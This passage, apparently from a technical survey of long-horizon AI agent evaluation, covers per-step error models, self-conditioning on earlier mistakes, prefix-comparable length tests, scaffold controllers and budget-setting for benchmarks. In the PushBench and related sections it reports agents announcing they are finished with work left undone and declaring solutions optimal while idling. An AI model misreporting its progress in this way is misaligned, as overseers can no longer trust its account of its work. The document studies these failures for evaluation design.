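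METR's repeated runs show that the risk differs between tasks. METR normally runs each task six times. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had the same half-life on every task, all six results would agree on at most about 7% of these tasks, rather than the observed two thirds or so.

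That rules out a single half-life for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant failure rate. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of such tasks can produce the kind of curve METR fits. However, Ord has since withdrawn the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant half-life of 1.5 hours, their success rate at 12 hours would be less than 1%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different ability.

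### Checking the assumptions

Each assumption of the basic model has consequences that an evaluator can check if the logs show which steps were right:

| Assumption | What would show it false |
|---|---|
| Every step is equally risky | Among runs with no error so far, the share that go wrong at the next step changes with its position |
| Every instance is equally risky | Repeated runs of the same instance agree more often than chance would allow |
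| Steps succeed or fail independently | Errors cluster, for example because one misread address format spoils many records |
| The agent repairs no errors | Some records are wrong at first and right at the end |
| One uncorrected error fails the run | A run passes with a wrong step |

If the agent repairs errors, the version with r also assumes that each error has the same chance of repair. This assumption is false if the agent repairs early errors more often than late ones, or repairs either all or none of the errors in a run.

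The first two assumptions are hard to check separately. If some instances are riskier than others, runs on the riskier ones tend to fail early, and the runs that remain are mostly on easier instances. The error rate across the remaining runs then falls at later steps, even if it is constant within each instance.

Evaluators should estimate p from only the steps up to and including the first error in each run. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that models made an error in 3.1% of reasoning steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of those that followed an error. The steps were not independent, but this dependence does not invalidate pⁿ when errors cannot be repaired, because a run fails at its first error and later steps cannot change the result. If both rates held throughout a long run, the average error rate would be 3.3%. Using that average would predict 3.5% success at 100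 steps, while the 3.1% rate gives the correct figure of 4.3%.

A good fit to the overall curve is weak evidence for a constant error rate. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on four kinds of task and compared three curve shapes. The pⁿ curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet in the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Early errors that carried over into later steps may explain part of that fall, but Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy declined as runs went on. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

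## Whether the same step becomes harder inside a longer task

The formula pⁿ gives every step the same chance of success, which can be wrong in two ways. In the database task, an agent may do worse on the 90th record than on the fifth because by then it has a long conversation and perhaps some mistakes in its context. It may also do worse on the same fifth record when the task has 100 records than when it has ten. An evaluator can detect an effect of position by scoring every step of a long run. Detecting an effect of target length requires running the same agent on the same steps in both a short task and a long one.

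### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues studied the effect of a step's position with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their values, adds them to a running sum and reports the result. If the sum is 57 and the next word's value is −32, the correct answer is 25. Task length is the number of turns multiplied by the number of words per turn, which the researchers set separately. The model has no tools, so this tests a model rather than an agent.

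In the main experiment, each turn contained one word and the models had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per step or less. At a constant 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

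The researchers also scored each turn by whether the model had changed its previous sum by the right amount, even if that sum was already wrong, so a single mistake did not make all later turns count as errors. Accuracy by this measure also fell as the runs went on. The prompt doesn't include the number of turns, so the first ten turns of a 100-turn run look the same as a ten-turn run. The fall must therefore come from the step's position in the run, not from the target length.

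Models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running sum, accuracy declined slowly, though less than in the full task. Most of the difficulty seems to come from keeping the running sum while also looking up values.

Results also depended on how the researchers divided the work into turns. With the total number of steps fixed, Qwen3-32B did worse with many turns of few words each. Gemma 3 12B did best with either very few or very many words per turn, and badly in between. An evaluator who lengthens a task by adding turns may therefore get a different result from one who puts more work into each turn.

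### What an altered history does

As a run goes on, the conversation gets longer and accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones in the same format, varying the share that were wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the conversation had the same number of turns, so any difference had to come from the errors.

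Even with an entirely correct history, models tended to do worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 because the text was longer. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors on later ones *self-conditioning*. They suggest that training on text prediction leads a model to continue an error-filled history with more errors.

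Larger models (more than 200 billion parameters), such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the researchers added errors to it.

Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show self-conditioning. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when all were correct. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The setup also removed earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the models worked on each turn afresh. Instructing Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this is possible here because the model needs only the last sum from earlier turns.

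Self-conditioning begins only after a run's first error, so it cannot explain why error-free runs became rare so quickly. It does lower partial-credit scores, as well as success in tasks where the agent could still have repaired its first mistake.

The evidence from agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one failure, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. Such loops can have other causes, and the study had no matching runs without earlier errors for comparison.

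Cleaning errors out of an agent's record can make the record false, because the errors may remain in the environment. An agent that writes a wrong postcode leaves it in the database, whereas the running-sum task has nothing outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. They then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same point with different versions of the record. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished entries, usually including the wrong one, that were correct at the end.

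When the record falsely showed that the agent had entered the right value, the score fell from 50% to 44%. The agent had no sign that the entry still needed correcting, which may explain the fall. More of these runs also used up their whole budget. When the record kept the error but included a note identifying it and giving the correct value, the score was 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. So the better scores after a corrected history in the running-sum task do not mean that deleting errors from an agent's record will help it.

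### Which part of a step becomes harder

A single accuracy figure per step can hide which part of the step is failing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B (with thinking switched off) a ledger of 400 records and scored three parts of each step separately. Each record contained a short code and two numbers. The model had to number the record, copy the code and add the numbers, or report a duplicate instead of the sum if the code had appeared before.

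Over 20 runs with different seeds, the model numbered all 8,000 records correctly and its error rate on the additions changed little, but it got worse at recognizing duplicates. Serval measured the *hazard*, which is the chance of an error at the next step when there has been none so far. For duplicates, it rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The hazard also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, so self-conditioning is unlikely to be the whole cause. However, that comparison included only five errors after step 200.

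The later steps were harder partly because some of their records repeated codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which was impossible in the early steps. When a code repeated after only 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so its performance on comparable repeats did not decline. However, it mistook new codes for old ones more often, once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Flagging customers who appear twice in the database would become harder in the same way as the list of earlier customers grew.

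Adding one is much easier than looking up a number and adding it, so the perfect record numbers are consistent with the failures on the running sum. The numbering still went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. In another test, Serval raised one number in the model's record by ten, and the model carried on from the wrong value in all 20 runs. The scoring rule that Sinha and colleagues used for single turns would count these continuations as correct, because each adds one to the number before it.

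All 20 runs recovered within two steps when a program that knew the correct number gave a reminder of it before every message. In the database task, a scaffold could similarly count the completed records and display the count before each turn.

### Results from later models

Sinha and colleagues also ranked the leading thinking models of September 2025 by how many words they could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet (432), Grok 4 (384) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (120). Newer models have since replaced all four.

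Models released in 2026 still do worse on longer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tests agents on command-line tasks made of successive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average (geometric mean) of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. They passed all six segments in 47% and 16% of runs. These shares would be close to 0.88⁶ and 0.74⁶ however the failures were spread over the segments, because the averages are geometric means, so the match does not show that the segments were equally hard.

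*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes. GPT-6 Astra's score on tasks with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell least when it worked inside the coding agent Codex CLI. But the 13-stage tasks are not longer versions of the short ones, and they may be harder for reasons other than length. Neither benchmark compares the same steps at two target lengths.

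### The prefix assumption

People who use results from tasks of one length to draw conclusions about another often make the *prefix assumption*, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a shorter one. The final results of the runs usually aren't enough to test this. If an agent completes 87% of 24-step tasks and 20% of 48-step tasks, it may do the first 24 steps equally well in both and fail later in the long ones, or it may already do worse during the first 24.

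To distinguish these cases, an evaluator needs prefix-comparable tasks, in which the short task is exactly the first part of the long one. The evaluator also needs a *checkpoint*, a step chosen in advance at which to record whether the run is still correct. Zhao ran four experiments of this kind in November 2026.

The task is a chain of small calculations. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists, a and b. Each step multiplies the current number by the next entry in a and adds the next entry in b:

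xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

If the starting number is 2 and the lists begin a = 3, 1 and b = 1, 2, the first two results are 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 and 1 × 7 + 2 = 9. Every result is between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic stays easy. The model reasons about the problem and then gives all the results in one reply.

Each experiment used 100 new instances, with eight runs per instance at each length. Zhao wrote down the main tests before seeing the results, but did not register these plans externally. Three of the experiments used Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48, a difference of 15.5 percentage points on identical steps.

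The other experiments had the same result. The last column shows the percentage of runs still correct at the end of the shorter length when the task stopped there, minus the percentage still correct at that point when the task continued. The difference is in percentage points.

| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
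| Replication, same sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Splitting the effect into parts | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Zhao first tried out the lengths on 20 other instances. The model got the first 24 steps right in every 48-step run, so there would have been almost nothing to detect by comparing 24 with 48 steps. Zhao then doubled the lengths, following rules also written in advance. The prefix assumption can therefore hold for a model at one pair of lengths and fail at another.

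On Qwen3-8B with the recommended settings, most of the difference between the 24-step and 48-step tasks appeared near the end of the steps they shared. There was no difference at step 6 and a difference of only two points at step 18. Of the runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed during the next six steps in the 24-step task, compared with 13.4% in the 48-step task. On gpt-oss-20b, the difference between the 48-step and 96-step tasks appeared earlier in the shared steps. In steps 25 to 30, 1.6% of the runs still correct failed in the 48-step task, compared with 7.2% in the 96-step task.

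A step's position also mattered, because for at least some instances the second half of a run was riskier than the first. If every step of an instance were equally risky, its success rate at the end would be the square of its rate at the halfway point. Zhao compared the share of completed runs with the average of these squares. The share was 50 to 63 percentage points lower in the 48-step runs of Qwen3-8B, depending on the experiment, and 13 points lower in the 96-step runs of gpt-oss-20b.

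### The sign-flip test

Some difference between two sets of runs would arise by chance even if the prefix assumption were true. To allow for this, Zhao compared each instance with itself. In this invented example, four instances have eight runs at each length:

| Instance | Correct at step 24, short task | Correct at step 24, long task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | +3 |
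| C | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 6 | −1 |

The differences add up to +5. If the target length had no effect, the two counts for each instance would come from the same distribution, so instance A would be just as likely to show −2 as +2, and likewise for the others. The test therefore keeps the sizes of the differences and adds them up under every combination of plus and minus signs. With four instances there are 16 combinations, and three of them give a total of +5 or more. The p-value is 3/16, or 19%, which is far too high to rule out chance.

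In Zhao's pilot, 65 instances did better in the short task, 17 did better in the long one and 18 did equally well. The 82 non-zero differences have too many possible combinations of signs to try them all, so a program flipped the signs at random 20,000 times. The p-value was below 0.0001.

Comparing each instance with itself keeps differences in difficulty between instances from adding noise. The test requires independent runs, and it shows only that the two prompts gave different chances of reaching the checkpoint correctly. To attribute the difference to a particular feature of the longer task, an evaluator has to vary that feature separately.

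Pairing is useful but not always necessary. To illustrate this after the fact, Zhao randomly split the 100 instances of an experiment into two halves, keeping only the short runs from one half and only the long runs from the other. An unpaired comparison of the two groups still detected the effect in all 200 such splits of the replication data and in 76% of the splits of the later Qwen3-8B experiment.

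### What made the early steps harder

When Zhao's task is doubled in length, the model has to produce twice as many results and find the right entries in lists that are twice as long. Zhao separated these two changes with two intermediate versions. In the first, Zhao gave the model the long lists but asked for only the first half of the results, which required an extra sentence in the prompt. The second was the short task with that sentence added, to check the sentence's effect.

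| Version | Entries in each list | Results requested | Extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 24 | 24 | No |
| Short task with the sentence | 24 | 24 | Yes |
| Long lists, short request | 48 | 24 | Yes |
| Long task | 48 | 48 | No |

Each version differs from the one above it by one change, except that the long task also drops the sentence. The three differences in accuracy at the checkpoint therefore add up to the total effect. Positive figures are percentage points of accuracy lost. For gpt-oss-20b, all lengths were doubled, and the figures add up only approximately because of rounding.

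| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Doubling the requested results and dropping the sentence | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists accounted for the largest part of the effect on both models. On Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than usually cause trouble for language models. The replies also became 1.42 times as long, so the cause may be harder lookup in the lists, longer reasoning or both.

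The errors do not settle this. In 727 of the 1,066 first errors Zhao checked, the model gave the value it would have got by using an entry one or two places away in the lists. But 402 errors also matched an entry five or six places away. Because only ten results are possible, many of these matches must be coincidences.

The effect of requesting more results is less certain. On Qwen3-8B it was 3.7 points in the replication and 1.3 in the later experiment, where the interval ran from −3.5 to 5.8. On gpt-oss-20b it was clearly positive, but part of it came from the 69 of 800 replies in the 96-step task that were unreadable or missing, which Zhao counted as failures. If all 69 had the first 48 steps right, the effect of requesting more results would shrink to as little as 2.7 points, though the total difference would still be at least 22.8 points.

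Zhao also tested calculations that do not depend on each other. The prompt contained every expression in full, so the model needed neither the previous result nor an entry from a list. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 right in 99.9% of runs when there were only 24 calculations, and 3.6 percentage points less often when there were 48. Length therefore affects independent calculations as well as chains. The data do not show whether the effect is stronger in chains, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure it.

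Qwen3-8B did much better when it received steps 25 to 48 as a new task with the correct 24th result as its starting number. The failure rate per six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. The shorter lists may explain this, but so may the removal of the model's earlier reasoning from the context. A scaffold can restart an agent this way only if it has a correct intermediate result.

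### Several tasks in one prompt

Independent tasks also interfere with each other when a model has to solve them together. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. They scored each question separately, so the drop in accuracy can't come from multiplying success rates across questions. They also measured single-question accuracy with new runs, so lucky selection can't explain the drop either.

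On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5 scored about seven points lower when ten questions shared a prompt. Several smaller open models lost more. There was no such loss on two sets of questions that needed little reasoning. Most replies used less than a quarter of the context window, so running out of context did not cause the loss.

The open models used fewer reasoning tokens per question as the number of questions, k, grew. Tokens per question were roughly proportional to kᵐ, with a median m of −0.54, so each of ten questions received about 29% of the reasoning it received alone. All questions lost about the same share, but the effect was worst for those that had needed long reasoning when asked alone. The researchers concluded that models behave as if they had a limited amount of reasoning to divide among the questions, although no one had set a limit.

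This explanation fits only part of Zhao's results. On the independent expressions, Qwen3-8B wrote 54 tokens per requested step in the short task and 48 in the long one. On the chains, the figure rose from 144 to 195, yet accuracy fell. These counts cover the whole output, not just the reasoning, but they give no sign that the model cut back on reasoning in the chains.

### A sudden drop in long answers

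If steps become harder as tasks get longer, success should fall faster than pⁿ. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in three repetitive tasks: shifting each letter in a string to the next one, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The study tested five models from 2025 without tools and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right.

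A constant, independent error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed high for short strings and then dropped sharply around a certain length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps. The researchers describe the curve with

success rate = exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)),

where N is the number of steps, β₀ is the error rate at the start and α sets how fast the error rate grows with N. If α is 1, this is the familiar pⁿ curve. With β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, success is 98% at 10 steps, 58% at 50 and practically zero at 100. With α = 1 it would still be 90% at 100 steps. Three other formulas with two adjustable numbers described the data about as well, so the sharp drop is much better established than this particular equation.

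The result differs from Mittal's, which favoured pⁿ in most of the combinations tested, but the experiments differ too. A curve of final results does not show which steps became harder. The later steps of a long string may fail more often than the earlier ones, or all of its steps may fail more often than those of a short string. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so adding one step to each problem added ten steps to the whole reply.

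Splitting the work helped here as well, at least for the stronger of two models. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the symbol strings in two separate halves, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136, and with three parts it rose to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it often made mistakes when combining the parts.

### From controlled tasks to agents

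The paired experiments cover two open models and one kind of arithmetic task, without tools. Zhao leaves open whether agent tasks that take people longer also have harder first steps. This matters for published curves of success against task length, because they can be read as the course of a single task only if the prefix assumption holds.

In the database task, an instruction that lists the customer numbers of all faulty records gets longer as the target length grows, much like Zhao's lists. An evaluator could instead give the agent the same 100 numbers at every target length and change only how many records it must correct. A difference at the tenth record would then have to come from the size of the request or its wording. If the agent received one customer number at a time, without knowing how many would follow, its first ten records would be the same task at every target length, as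 in the running-sum experiment. Any decline on later records would be an effect of position.

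## Stopping early, repeating work and running out of budget

An agent can fail a 100-record task without getting any record wrong. It may correct 60 records and announce that it has finished, correct the same 20 records several times, lose count of how many remain, or run out of budget before it finishes. The formula pⁿ accounts only for errors in individual steps, so it doesn't cover these failures.

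How often agents stop early or run out of budget depends on the agent and on the budget. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) gave 14 models 47 simulated cases in which the agent arranges care for a patient, with a limit of 150 actions. Of the 1,053 runs that missed a required outcome, 71% ended because the agent closed the case itself and 21% because it reached the limit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found roughly the reverse on command-line tasks with a limit of 90 minutes, where 79% of the unsuccessful runs timed out and 19% ended because the agent stopped by itself. A tight limit ends many runs before the agent can stop early, so the limits may explain part of this difference.

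### The design of PushBench

Cai and colleagues built PushBench, published in May 2026, to study these failures with items that are easy to handle one at a time. Let Dₜ be the set of distinct items the agent has submitted after t actions, and let V(x) be 1 if the checker accepts item x and 0 otherwise. The verified count is

valid countₜ = |{x ∈ Dₜ : V(x) = 1}|,

and the run succeeds if this count reaches the target N within the budget B.

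PushBench has two families of tasks. In the repository family, the agent looks for items in copies of three Python projects and submits the identifiers of those it finds. There are nine instances at each target of 10, 25, 50 and 100 items. In the work-unit family, each item is a small job, such as checking a field in a data file or repairing a file's metadata. There are six lists of jobs at each target of 3, 5, 10 and 20 jobs.

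The researchers ran three OpenAI models in two scaffolds, a plain loop and one built with the framework LangGraph. They also varied the *controller*, the part of the scaffold that handles each action the model proposes. The standard controller carries out each action. The gated controller does too, except that it does not let the model end the run while the count is below N. The tracking controller adds to this gate its own record of submitted items and search pages. It removes duplicates from submissions, and when the model repeats a search, it moves to the next unseen page.

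The table gives the share of the 36 repository instances that each combination solved:

| Model | Scaffold | Standard | Gated | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Plain loop | 3% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | LangGraph | 8% | 3% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | Plain loop | 31% | 33% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | LangGraph | 31% | 39% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain loop | 31% | 47% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | LangGraph | 17% | 22% | 78% |

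Many of the standard and gated combinations succeeded at ten items but often had no successes at 50 or 100. With tracking, all three models still solved some of the 100-item tasks and submitted no duplicates at any target length.

### Why blocking false completion was not enough

Under the standard controller in LangGraph, GPT-5.4 stopped early in 21 of 36 runs, ran out of budget in nine and succeeded in six. The gated controller raised the number of successes only to eight, and on average about three quarters of the model's submissions under it were duplicates. GPT-4.1 mini never stopped early under the standard controller, so a rule against stopping early could hardly help it. It ran out of budget in 33 of 36 runs, after using most of the budget on duplicate submissions.

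*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) reports a similar result for a rule that requires evidence before an agent may finish. When agents started from unfinished work that could still be completed, the rule cut premature endings from 40 of 66 runs to none. When runs that started from finished work are included, properly supported completions rose only from 92 to 97 of 132.

Some agents stop early because they have not found a way to continue. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome and broke no rule rose from 30% to 92%. Without the route, all 87 of the model's incomplete runs ended before the action limit, so a higher limit would probably not have helped.

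An agent that isn't allowed to stop can also do nothing. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents optimising a program for a graphics processor. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to one billion. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, even after prompts to continue, and 98% of the last 1,500 sessions contained no tool call.

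Extra work can also do harm. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that in successful runs of coding agents, a median of 35% to 60% of the actions, depending on the setting, came after the program was first correct. In some other runs, the agent later broke a correct fix.

### What the tracking controller contributed

The tracking controller succeeds partly because it remembers more and partly because it does some of the collecting itself. Cai and colleagues tested its components separately with GPT-4.1 in LangGraph. Filtering out duplicates ended repeated submissions, but success was no higher than under the gated controller. Remembering search pages raised success from 31% under the standard controller to 44%, and adding the duplicate filter left it at 44%. The other two thirds of the gain, which brought success to 72%, came from a buffer of items seen in earlier searches, from which the controller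 itself can submit items.

This is even clearer in the work-unit family. No standard or gated combination completed any tasks, whereas a controller that tracked unfinished jobs completed 25% to 50%. But GPT-5.4 got no jobs accepted in 48 runs under the standard controller, even though some lists required only three. Agents kept inspecting files or never submitted their work, so these failures did not come from losing count. The tracking controller sent agents back to the next job and made them run the checker. The zero scores therefore provide little evidence about longer targets.

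A strong model may need less enforcement. GPT-5.4 solved 72% of the repository tasks with a general-purpose memory that recorded its searches and submissions but did not block or correct anything. GPT-4.1 mini solved 6% with the same memory. Anthropic describes a coding scaffold that also keeps progress outside the model. One agent turns the specification into a task list, and another works through it one feature at a time.

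How the scaffold presents the record of progress also affects the model's errors. In the ledger experiment by Serval, showing the model a list of earlier codes before each record roughly halved the hazard of an error in recognizing duplicates. But with the list, the model got the record number wrong at some point in all 20 runs, which it had never done without it. For the database task, a simple count may therefore be safer than a growing list of finished records.

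### Claude Code and Codex at 50 and 100 items

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, each solved seven of nine repository tasks at 50 items but only three of nine at 100. Both agents could ask the checker for their current count at any time. Adding a prompt with a checklist for tracking accepted items, duplicates and searches did not change any of these results.

With only nine instances, the 95% interval is about 12% to 65% for three successes and about 45% to 94% for seven, so the two overlap. If the target made no difference, at least seven of the ten successes would fall among the shorter tasks about 8% of the time by chance. The same drop appeared in all four combinations of agent and prompt, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the combinations shared the same instances, so they are not four independent experiments.

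### A budget that shrinks as the task grows

The controlled repository experiments have another weakness. Their budgets rose with the target, but not in proportion to it:

| Target (items) | Budget (actions) | Actions per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 60 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 180 | 1.8 |

Suppose an agent always needs exactly two actions per item. With ten items, it finishes with ten actions to spare, and with 50 items, it finishes on its last allowed action. With 100 items, it needs 200 actions but is allowed only 180. Its success rate therefore drops from 100% at 50 items to zero at 100, although it handles each item exactly as well.

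One PushBench action can submit several items, so the limits were less tight than they look. Under the tracking controller in LangGraph, the reported averages range from 0.8 to 2.5 valid items per action. Even at the lowest of these rates, 100 items would take about 128 actions, well within the limit of 180. All the failed runs in this group used up their budget, but most had probably got stuck rather than needed a few more actions. For GPT-4.1 under the standard controller, the reported averages are 0.4 and 0.7 items per action. At those rates, 100 items would take between 143 and 260 actions, so the limit could well have decided the result. Rerunning the 100-item tasks with 300 actions, the same allowance per item as at the shortest target, would show how much of the drop came from the budget.

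### Setting the budget

A constant allowance per item can still make the budget tighter on short tasks than on long ones. In the database example, the evaluator allows five actions per record at every length. An agent that uses ten actions to explore the database and four to correct each record needs all 50 of its actions at 10 records, but only 410 of 500 at 100 records. A budget of B = a + cN avoids this, where a covers work that does not grow with the task, c is the allowance per record and N is the number of records.

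Chance also affects short tasks more than long ones. If an agent needs four actions per record on average, with a standard deviation of two, and the records are independent, the standard deviation of the total for N records is 2√N, or about six actions for ten records and 20 for 100. If the limit for the whole run is set at five actions per record, the agent exceeds it in about 6% of ten-record runs and almost none of the 100-record runs. An agent that needs 5.5 actions per record on average, with the same standard deviation, finishes within the limit in about 21% of ten-record runs but fewer than 1% of 100-record runs. Under the same rule, longer tasks therefore raise the first agent's completion rate and lower the second's.

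No formula can therefore give every agent the same slack at every length, but evaluators can set the limit so high that few runs reach it at any length. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, sets the limit for each level of a task 20% above the 90th percentile of the duration of demonstrations at that level. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) instead allows three steps more than the shortest route to the goal, which leaves 60% to spare on a route of five steps but only 10% on a route of 30.

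Evaluators can check whether a limit is high enough by raising it. In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research questions, success rose when the limit went from five tool calls to ten but hardly changed at 15. The share of runs that hit the limit also fell sharply and then levelled off, so a limit of ten was probably enough. On the web tasks of *Odysseys* (2026), doubling the limit from 100 to 200 steps raised the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed perfectly from 44.5% to 76.5%, so the score at 100 steps mostly showed how far the agent had got by then. Even at 200 steps, 14.5% of the runs reached the limit.

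A limit can also change a run that never reaches it. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. No run used up its time, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Yet the agent scored 14.3 points higher when it was told it had eight hours. With the shorter limit, it often stopped after about an hour. GLM-5.3 scored the same on this task with eight hours as with 16. The instruction in a length-controlled test should therefore describe the budget the same way at every length, for instance as an allowance per record.

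### Reporting runs that the budget ended

Suppose that 27 runs at 100 records end as follows:

| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| All records correct | 12 |
| At least one record wrong | 5 |
| Agent stopped with records left | 4 |
| Budget used up | 6 |

The success rate within the budget is 12 out of 27, or 44%. Leaving out the six runs that hit the limit would give 12 out of 21, or 57%, and would reward an agent for being too slow to finish. *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, counts unfinished runs as failures and keeps all its tasks in the denominator for this kind of score.

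The evaluator can only give a range for the agent's success rate with unlimited actions. The rate would be 44% if all six unfinished runs eventually failed and 67% if they all succeeded. The same reasoning gives Claude Opus 4.6 a range of 76.5% to 91% on *Odysseys*. A wide range suggests that the budget was too small.

An evaluator estimating the hazard of an error can treat an unfinished run as *right-censored*. If a run stops after 500 actions with no error, it counts as 500 actions without an error, and whether the agent would have made one later is treated as unknown. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs this way if they reach a limit fixed in advance, but not if they end because the scaffold could not parse the agent's output, since the agent caused that ending.

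This works if the evaluator measures progress in actions, because every run then has the same cut-off. It is riskier if progress is measured in completed records. A struggling agent may complete only 40 records in 500 actions, while a successful one completes 90. The cut-off then comes at an earlier record in the runs that were more likely to fail, so the estimated hazard for later records is too low.

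### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0

A final score also doesn't show when the agent did the work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran its checker every 30 minutes during each run as well as at the end. The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 77 command-line tasks in 13 fields. The tasks include repairing a faulty scientific analysis and rebuilding a program from examples of its output. Each of 15 models attempted each task once, with a three-hour limit and an average cost of about $48 per run.

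The checker scores each task from 0 to 1, and a task counts as solved at 0.95 or above. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32. The median successful run took 57 minutes, but 42% of all solves came after the first hour and 21% after the second. Almost all of GPT-6 Astra's solves came within the first hour, while Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took a median of 121 minutes. After one hour, Hunyuan hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 13th instead of eighth.

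Only small differences separate these middle ranks. Hunyuan hy4 had solved 15 tasks by the end, the same number as Gemini 3.8 Flash and only three more than GLM-5.3, and each model had only one run per task. Several of the researchers also work at Tencent, which develops Hunyuan. The exact ranks are therefore uncertain, though the dependence on the time limit is well supported.

A check after one hour of a three-hour run also differs from a run with a one-hour limit, because an agent with less time may pace itself differently. Cole and colleagues avoided this problem by making separate runs at each limit, from 1/128 of the full time upwards. The models' ranking still changed with the limit. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at limits of up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Claude was ten points ahead at the full limit.

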